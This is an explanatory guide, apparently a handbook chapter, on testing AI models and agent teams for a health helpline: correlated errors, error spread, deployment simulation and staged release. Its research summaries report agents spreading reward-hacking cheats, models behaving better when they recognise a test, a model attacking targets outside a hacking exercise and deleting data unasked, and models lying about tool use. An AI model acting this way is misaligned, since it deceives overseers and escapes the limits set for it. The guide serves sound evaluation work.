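A team that trains its own models can try to make their errors less alike. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how to reduce the chance that every model gets a particular case wrong. One way is to split the training data and train each model on a separate part. If each model then has a 10% chance of getting the case wrong, the chance that two models both get it wrong is 1%. But each model learns from less data and may be less accurate.

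Another way is to train several models on all the data, each from a different random starting point. This works if the errors come mainly from chance in the training process, and the proof requires a learning method whose predictions stay stable when the data change. Such methods need so much data that Cohen and colleagues consider splitting the data more practical in most cases.

Neither method can make up for missing data. If only 1 in 1,000 messages describes a certain drug reaction, a small training set may contain none, and every model trained on it may then miss the reaction. A training set needs about 4,600 messages to reduce the chance of having no examples to 1%. The health line has another problem, because two versions of the same rented model would share whatever that model learned before the team's own training.

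### Choosing a second model or judge

The team should compare candidates on its own messages, because a leaderboard can't show which of the first model's misses another model would catch. Kohli's estimates stabilised after about 200 labelled items. For the health line, a sensible minimum is 200 urgent messages in the second language, and the nurses would need to read about 2,000 random messages to find them. Sampling only from messages the current model flagged would exclude all of its misses.

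Suppose the current model misses 80 of the 200, and the team tries two candidates:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses on its own | 60 | 80 |
| Misses that the current model shares | 50 | 36 |
| Current model's misses that it catches | 30 | 44 |
| Error correlation with the current model | 0.58 | 0.08 |

Candidate A misses fewer messages on its own, so it is the better replacement or backup. Candidate B is the better second reader because using it alongside the current model reduces misses from 80 to 36.

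The team should check whether the difference could be due to chance. Suppose all three models miss 26 of the messages. The current model and A miss another 24 that B catches, and the current model and B miss 10 that A catches. If A and B were equally good at catching the messages the current model misses, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 10 would occur less than 3% of the time.

The team then needs to count false alarms among routine messages. If B read only the second group's messages, the nurses would receive about 11,000 more genuine emergencies a day. They would run out of time if B also wrongly flagged more than about 7.5% of that group's routine messages. The managers should also compare the pair with lowering the current model's threshold for the second language, which is cheaper. In the earlier example, lowering the threshold caught 90% of the group's emergencies but produced 25,000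 false alarms a day. Adding B catches only 82%, so it would have to produce far fewer false alarms to be worth buying.

With more than two models, the team can choose them one at a time, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) suggests. At each step, it adds the model that provides the most information about the right answer beyond what the chosen models already provide. In their tests on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews, this worked better than picking the most accurate models, but it cannot remove every shared error. In their theory, even an unlimited number of models that are each right 80% of the time would together be wrong about 9% of the time if the underlying correlation were 0.4.

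Choosing a judge requires examples of both good and bad work. If the health line wants a model to check draft replies to patients, nurses could pick 200 replies they consider unsafe and 200 they consider sound. The team would count how many unsafe replies each candidate approves and how many sound ones it rejects. The unsafe replies should come from the model that will write the real drafts, because a judge may catch other models' mistakes and still approve the writing model's.

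The team should repeat these tests whenever either supplier updates its model. Between tests, the nurses should keep reading a random sample of messages that neither model flags, because two models that miss the same emergency give no sign that anything is wrong.

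## Estimating how errors spread among AI agents

Two models reading the same message can make the same mistake independently. AI agents can also pass mistakes on, because each works from what another has written. The seventh check estimates how far one error would spread before something stopped it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an agent repeatedly plans, acts and observes the result. In a team, what one agent observes is often another's output.

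### How an error passes as valid work

Suppose the health line uses five agents to follow up routine messages. The first summarises the patient's message, the second adds the medical record, the third decides what appointment the patient needs, the fourth books it and the fifth writes to the patient.

A patient says they stopped taking a blood thinner on Monday after a nosebleed. The first agent writes "takes a blood thinner, had a nosebleed". The second finds the prescription in the record, which seems to confirm the summary. The third chooses a routine check-up, the fourth books it for nine days later, and the fifth sends the patient a confirmation. Only the first agent made a mistake, but the patient may develop a clot before anyone asks about the blood thinner.

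Ordinary software catches some errors when one program passes data to another. A booking program, for example, will reject 31 February. Free text lacks this check, because a false sentence is as easy to read as a true one. Summaries also leave out the details that would expose an error, and Pan and colleagues list such "compressed handoffs" among the ways networks of agents fail. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that runs that produce wrong results often finish without a clear error signal. In a forecasting example from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a chain of agents reached a confident probability because the later agents did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

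### Errors along a chain

If n independent steps are each right with probability p, the chance that all are right is p<sup>n</sup>. When each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 20 steps succeeds 82% of the time, and a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37%.

Li, Liu and colleagues (*The Ineliminable Anchor*, 2026) point out that the formula doesn't strictly require the steps to be independent. If p is the lowest chance that a step is right when all earlier steps were right, the whole chain is right at least p<sup>n</sup> of the time. They also work out how far apart checks can be. If steps are each 99% reliable, the chain needs a check every ten steps to keep each stretch between checks at least 90% reliable. If each check corrects 90% of faulty stretches and never spoils a sound one, the 100-step chain succeeds at least 91% of the time.

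The team can multiply reliabilities it measured separately for each agent only if the agents fail independently, and agents built on the same model often fail together. In an extreme case, all 20 steps fail on the same 1% of messages. The chain then succeeds 99% of the time, not the 82% that multiplying gives, but no later agent catches the failures, and they may all be in the second language.

Errors can also make later errors more likely. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the error rate at later steps in models that answer without reasoning first, while a reasoning model's error rate stayed fairly stable. But later agents sometimes repair a mistake, so a chain can succeed even though one step failed. Reid and colleagues note that software suits agents because tests expose errors quickly. Nobody can run a program to check whether a summary of a patient's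 message is right, so repairs will probably be rarer on the health line.

### Errors that fan out

Several agents often read the same output. The average number of new errors that one error causes is the number of readers multiplied by the share that accept it. If each wrong output reaches three agents and 40% accept it, each error causes 1.2 more on average, so the error spreads. After ten rounds, there are about 32 wrong outputs on average, including the first.

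A check that halves acceptance to 20% lowers the average number of new cases caused by each case to 0.6. An error then produces 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6), or about 2.5 cases on average, before it dies out. Epidemiologists use the same calculation for infections, where 1 also separates outbreaks that die out from those that can keep growing.

Luck matters when a test uses only a few errors. Even at 1.2, about 56% of errors die out. A team that tested its system with two errors would see both die out almost a third of the time and might conclude that the system was safe. With ten errors, all would die out only about 0.3% of the time.

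This estimate also assumes that agents accept or reject an error independently. Suppose instead that 40% of errors are accepted by every agent and 60% by none. The average at the first handover is still 1.2, but the errors that every agent accepts triple in each round. If a check catches half of these errors, the other half keep tripling, and the figure of 2.5 no longer holds. This could easily happen if the checker runs on a similar model, since it may miss the same errors. The team should therefore measure acceptance separately for each kind of error.

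### The most common failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), the best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams. Six experts read 150 records of agents at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. Once three annotators could apply the types consistently, the researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to label 1,642 records from seven systems.

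| Group | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps; not recognising that the task is finished |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against the agent's own stated reasoning; drifting off the task |
| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly; checking partly or not at all |

Agents rarely withheld information (0.85% of failures) or ignored each other (1.9%), so more messages between them would probably not have helped much. The checks were often superficial. One system wrote a chess program that passed review because the code compiled, though the program did not follow the rules of chess. When the researchers added a check against the task's overall purpose, the system's success rate rose by 15.6%.

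These figures describe models from 2025 and earlier, such as GPT-4o. o1 found only 77% of the failures that experts had marked. Some of the failure types may not be failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer models and found that Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and 59% of its failed ones.

### First mistakes and missed repairs

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) traced errors through a chain of three agents answering 673 multiple-choice questions. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question after seeing that answer, and a critic could revise the result. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

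When GPT-4o was the planner, it answered 40% of standardised exam questions wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini. Barrak concludes that a flawed first plan is the best predictor of failure. However, the scoring favours this conclusion because any question that all three agents get wrong counts as the planner's failure, even if the question is simply hard.

Later agents also made a big difference. GPT-4o's 213 wrong plans on the exam questions led to at most 84 wrong final answers, 60 from the team in which GPT-4o filled all three roles and 24 from the team in which Claude and Gemini followed it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) concludes from 3,211 failed runs that failures of repair, checking and agreement matter more than isolated first errors. The two findings are compatible, since an uncorrected early mistake involves both a first error and a failure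 to repair it.

Barrak also compared simple handovers with structured ones, in which agents pass on their work in a fixed, validated format. The largest gain was on programming questions, where a team of three Claude agents improved from 61% to 98%. But Claude's first answers were right 96% of the time in the structured runs, compared with 54% when it answered alone. Most of the gain therefore appeared before any handover, and the new format probably helped the model to answer as well as to pass answers on. Structured teams cost two to three times as much as a single model and could take 20 to 25 seconds instead of about two.

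### How cheating spreads

An agent can also copy another's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so honest code failed that test. An agent could pass it by writing code to produce the wrong answer, but the instructions forbade this.

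Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated. At that rate, if three agents read each entry, each cheat would lead to about one new cheat, which is the threshold between cheating dying out and spreading. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected work from the record would reduce cheating.

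Warnings worked best when they came early. When agents could see one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent cut this to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the cheat had been accepted into the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Without warnings, the share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Much of the initial 11% can't have come from the planted cheater, which had only six neighbours, even though the rise looks like contagion. Some agents cheated without seeing anyone else do it, perhaps because they saw honest teammates fail. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

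The experiments with the shared record are stronger evidence, because Vaid changed one thing at a time. But an ordinary factual error may spread less than the cheat did, since the cheat was unusually tempting: nothing else could pass the test. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Unwanted behaviour has also spread among agents outside the laboratory. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, agents picked it up from a message board, though those that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

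### When no agent is responsible for the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

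With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. On the second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Testing an agent alone, or on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

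Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm if they found it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to an ordinary team's safety score across all five models.

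| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Name a lead and write a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the programmers and had authority to change any part of the system. The manager wrote the document before dividing the work. Only combining the two helped fairly reliably, and having agents review each other's work did not. Discussion can also dilute expert knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* found that teams tend to average expert and non-expert views, especially as they grow.

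The agents in those teams all had the same goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for all users, using 77 scenarios across four settings.

The clinic was fully booked, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine one. When facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate agents using Claude Opus 5 succeeded 70% of the time and the coordinator 85%. For GPT-5.6-sol, the figures were 57% and 93%. In 80% of Opus 5's failures, the patient had no timely appointment even though some agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Firmer instructions, including a rule against offering urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate across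 all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%.

In group bookings, agents often paid before reading messages from the others. The researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, and 46% succeeded with no changes. Letting only a lead agent pay made almost no difference (47%), but blocking payment until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. A lead did help teams that shared a computing budget, where no agent had been setting priorities. The right remedy therefore depends on why the team fails, which the health line has to find out by testing its own agents.

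### Inserting errors before release

The most direct test is to put a known error into a handover between agents and track how far it spreads. Pan and colleagues class this as accelerated testing, because it makes rare failures common enough to measure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes earlier work that inserted faults and altered replays to trace which agent and step caused a failure.

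The health line's team could start with 200 past cases for which nurses agree on the right outcome. It would replay each case with a copy of the booking system, pause at one handover, change a single fact and let the agents finish. Repeating this for each of four handovers takes 800 runs. The team should also run all 200 cases unaltered, because Vaid's networks show that some errors would have appeared without the change.

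The inserted errors should come from the agents' own past mistakes. In one of Vaid's experiments, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat written by another agent, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. Errors that staff invent might therefore make the system look safer than it is.

For each run, the team records how many later outputs repeat the error, which agent stops it and whether it reaches the patient. It should save every handover, so that it can tell whether a failure arose in the plan, the handover, the action or the check, a division that *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses. The team then repeats the test with each remedy:

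- **Structured handovers.** Each medical claim has its own field, next to the patient's words that support it. "Takes a blood thinner" would need a quotation, and software can reject a claim whose quotation is missing or does not appear in the message.
- **Independent checks.** A different model compares the planned appointment with the patient's original message. It must not rely on the summary. As Li and colleagues argue, a checker that sees only the system's own record can't settle a question when the same record would fit either answer.
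- **A named safety lead.** One agent is responsible for the final result, follows a written safety document and can change any other agent's work.

Suppose 120 of the 200 errors inserted at the first handover reach the patient with free text, and 40 do with an independent check. Every case in this test contains an error, but in real use perhaps 1% would. Of 10,000 patients, 100 would then have an error in their summary, and the check would reduce the number of these errors that reach the patient from 60 to 20. If the check also introduced an error into 1% of the 9,900 sound cases, it would create 99 new errors, more than the 40 it stopped.

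This is a realistic danger, since the critics in Barrak's study sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. The health line's check is worth using only if it spoils fewer than about 0.4% of sound cases. The 200 unaltered cases are too few to show this, and the team would need about 750, with none spoiled, to be reasonably confident.

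## Forecasting how often a released model will fail

The eighth check is to estimate how many failures the service should expect once everyone is using the new model. Suppose the health line now sends every patient an automatic reply, and the team wants to replace the model that writes these replies. The team most fears false reassurance, where a reply tells someone with an urgent problem that they can safely wait. The line sends a million replies a day, and the team can read only a small fraction of that number before launch.

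### What a clean test proves

Suppose nurses read the new model's replies to 3,000 randomly chosen messages and find no false reassurance. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean result in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The team wants the highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A team that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. But if the model gives a million replies a day, 1,000 of them would fail at that rate.

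| Trials with no failures | Highest plausible rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The nurses would need 25 days to read three million replies, even if they did nothing else. A single failure in 3,000 trials would also raise the highest plausible rate considerably, to about 0.16%, or 1,600 failures a day.

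The calculation assumes that the nurses notice every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles. The calculation also doesn't show who the failures affect. Urgent messages in the second language make up 5% of the total, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about 150 of them. Finding no failures in those 150 is compatible with a 2% failure rate in that group, and all 1,000 daily failures could occur there.

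### Replaying real conversations with the new model

The team can test far more replies if software does the reading. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with an unreleased model in five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
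2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies that the grader marks as failures is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

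The fifth step is the most valuable because the developer learns whether the forecast was accurate. Few safety tests include a similar step.

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about tool use. Another OpenAI model graded the conversations, so the "real" rates also depend on that model's grading.

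### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of difficult test prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These covered nine of the 20 categories. Across three releases, the real rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

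Forecasts based on the difficult prompts were wrong six times, three of them on extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremist-content prompts, so the forecasts were for no change, but at one release the real rate rose twentyfold, from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies.

The 92% figure overstates the accuracy a developer could count on, because nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Across all 27 cases, including both large and small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

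Forecasting the rate itself is harder than forecasting its direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a true rate of 10 would typically be about 7 or 15. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
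|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers registered their scoring method before looking at the real rates. It gave larger penalties to forecasts that made the actual counts less probable. They compared the simulation's forecasts with a simple one, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66).

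Fabricated facts hurt the simulation's overall accuracy most, and without that category it would have beaten assuming no change. The result is therefore fragile, but it still doesn't support the claim that simulation is the better method. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast matters, and in 3 of the 9 where they changed less. This makes sense, because assuming no change works well until a model behaves differently.

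The timing also weakens the evidence. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones in April, after the release but before any of them had seen the outcomes. The original forecasts did not beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change by a statistically significant margin.

### Where the errors came from

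Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. It implied that the behavior would become less common than in GPT-5.2, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations with users. Since the users' messages came from the right period, any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation explained most of the largest errors. If it had imitated live conditions perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was a difference between their sampling software and the live product's, which they have since corrected.

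The other source of error is that what people ask changes over time. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, so the most recent conversations are probably the best ones to replay.

Runs are harder to simulate when the model uses tools. A coding agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have since changed, and running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge comparing a simulated run with a real one mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only network services.

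The search for new misbehaviour in step three has had only one success. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other new kind of misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during the period. For GPT-5.4, they assumed the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. On that assumption, they ruled out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000 replies. On the health line, a failure just below that limit would happen 28 times a day.

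### A forecast for the health line

The health line's team could replay 100,000 recent messages and have a second model grade the replies. Suppose the grader marks 110 as false reassurance, and the nurses review those and confirm only eight. When failures are this rare, even a good grader will raise more false alarms than true ones.

The team also needs to know how many failures the grader misses. If it catches 160 of 200 replies that nurses have already judged unsafe, its catch rate is 80%, so the eight confirmed failures suggest a true total of about ten. That is 10 per 100,000 replies, or 100 a day, whereas the grader's raw count would have given an estimate of 1,100 a day.

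Eight is a small number, so chance alone could put the actual count anywhere from about 40 to 200 failures a day, and errors in the simulation could widen that range. The team should write down the forecast and the range before release. It should also replay the same messages with the current model, because flaws in the simulation will tend to affect both models and partly cancel out in the comparison.

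### When models recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it will in real use. Williams and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or a test. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of those simulated by replaying chats, and 99% to 100% of runs from conventional tests. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions. This is strong evidence that the simulated conversations look real, at least to that model.

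Evidence from newer models doing longer tasks is less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, done by a mixture of models.

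OpenAI removed the runs in which either model had expressed such awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags. This filter could not remove runs in which a model had suspicions but didn't write them down. The grader also judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Astra probably did behave better, but some of the fall from 73 to 34 could reflect misbehaviour that had become harder to see.

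### A version for outsiders

Private conversations are the best material for a simulation, and only the developer has them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which people donated in return for free access to ChatGPT. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with recent OpenAI models.

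In Williams and colleagues' comparison, forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough ranking, but not for choosing between models with similar failure rates. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though this difference could be due to chance.

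WildChat is much less useful for agents. In the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. An outside auditor of the health line would do better to ask another health service for anonymised messages. The auditor would also need access to the new model before its release.

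### Extrapolating to the riskiest message in a million

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. On the health line, a failure at that rate would happen five times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to forecast failures that have not yet appeared in any test.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might get a safe reply 9,999 times and a dangerous one once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query gets a bad reply its elicitation probability. Two queries can both get safe replies in a test even though one is a thousand times as risky as the other. The researchers measure this risk directly, so they can learn even from queries that got only safe replies.

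They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Among n queries, the riskiest should score near the level that only 1 in n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives

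ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability. Because a is negative, the forecast risk rises with n.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest risk by the same fraction. Suppose that fraction is two-thirds on the health line, and the riskiest of 1,000 test messages has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous reply:

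| Messages | Chance of a dangerous reply to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

If all messages followed this pattern, the line would send slightly more than one dangerous reply a day. A test with one reply to each of 1,000 messages would almost certainly have produced no dangerous replies.

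### How well the extrapolation works

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

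Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because a computer can calculate that without generating any replies. However, a model could word the same recipe in many other ways. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

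The forecasts assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. The experiments ensured this by drawing both from one pool. Real attackers change their questions when the first ones fail, and patients may write about an illness that appeared after the team collected its test messages. The method can correct for a test set that is too small, but it can't correct for these differences between the test queries and later ones.

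Measuring a 1 in 10,000 chance by brute force also takes tens of thousands of replies to each message. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of replies needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The health line's nurses use the same principle when they read more of the suspicious messages and count each one for less. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so a service that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to run it.

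Their results also show that a single reply to each request can miss most of the requests a model will eventually answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. An innocent rewording of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. The health line should therefore test each complaint in several wordings, since frightened patients will not all describe chest pain the same way.

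Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but this was a fairly easy test. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were rewordings of requests already in the test set. There were also only about twice as many unseen queries as test queries.

### Why adversarial tests are still necessary

In adversarial testing, people or programs try to make a model fail. This is the best way to find severe failures, because testers can directly test the situations they fear. For example, the UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. According to the system card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 54,218 ordinary coding tasks had produced no flags at the highest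 severity level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a wider misaligned plan.

Using the 60 in 499 result to forecast failures in ordinary use requires knowing how often users create such situations. Suppose the health line receives a million messages a day and its new model gives false reassurance in 10% of a set of difficult cases. The line will send ten dangerous replies a day if 1 in 10,000 real messages is that difficult, and 1,000 if 1 in 100 is. OpenAI similarly warns that error rates on its own difficult prompts do not represent average use.

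Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can mislead by finding a failure so contrived that no user would trigger it, or by missing a common one because the testers looked in the wrong place. Replaying ordinary messages catches common failures but can easily miss rare, disastrous ones. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages would happen on the health line about every ten days, yet a simulation of a million messages would miss it about 90% of the time. The team needs both kinds of test and should keep their results separate. One dangerous reply to a realistic difficult message may be reason enough to delay a launch, whatever the forecast failure rate.

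### What old conversations cannot show

Replayed conversations contain messages that people wrote to a different model. Suppose a patient writes about indigestion, the current model asks whether the pain has spread, and the patient replies that it has reached the left arm. Suppose also that the new model wouldn't ask this. A replay would test the new model's replies to the two messages separately. The new model might handle the message about the arm perfectly, but in real use that patient would never have written it.

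In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns instead of one. Services in which the model guides the conversation may need simulated users who respond to what it writes. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the bank Nubank, where a language model plays customers with bank card problems. The simulated scores closely tracked the real ones across four released versions, which is encouraging, though the sample is very small. The bank then compared 29 configurations of freely available models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. In a live trial, the chosen model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points. The simulation can therefore pick a good candidate, though this result doesn't show whether it wrongly rejected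 others.

Simulated customers also can't show how real ones will change over months. Patients may learn which words get a quick reply, or stop writing after a bad one. The check on GPT-5.4's forecasts covered only the second and third weeks after release, so it would have missed most such slow changes. Retraining adds another feedback loop, because the new model's replies, and patients' ratings of them, will enter the next model's training data. Old conversations don't contain those replies, so the team has to look for both effects among live users, starting with a small number.

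## Releasing in stages and deciding when to stop

The ninth check is the release itself. Deployment simulation can't show how patients will respond to the new model, so the health line's team brings it in gradually:

1. Run the new version unseen beside the old one.
2. Rehearse the return to the old version, called a rollback.
3. Give the new version to 1% of patients, chosen at random. This is a canary release, named after the birds that warned miners of gas.
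4. Widen it to 10% and then 50%, waiting for results at each step.
5. Keep some patients on the old version for several months, for comparison.

### Running the new version unseen

In shadow running, the service sends a copy of each live message to the new version and records its reply, but the patient receives only the old version's reply. If the old version gives false reassurance in 1 of 10,000 replies, comparing the two versions on every message would probably reveal within six hours if the new one doubled that rate. The automatic grader would mark about 1,100 replies a day from each version, and the nurses could check them in under half an hour.

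The team has to stop the new version from booking appointments or writing to patients' records, since those actions would be real. It also has to watch the load, because running both versions on every message would take about 83,000 requests an hour, and a provider that can handle only 60,000 would fail. Copying only 40% of messages to the new version would keep the total below that limit, and the comparison would then take 14 hours.

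Patients never see the new version's replies, so shadow running can't show how they would respond either. Finding that out takes live patients.

### What to decide before the first patient

The team should write down its decisions before it sees any results, because people who have spent months on a release can usually find a reason to accept a bad result.

| Decision | The health line's answer |
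|---|---|
| Measures | False reassurance confirmed by nurses, for each language; share of patients who write again; length of the nurses' queue |
| Limits | Stop at six confirmed cases in one day in the 1% group; do not widen if either language group does worse than on the old version |
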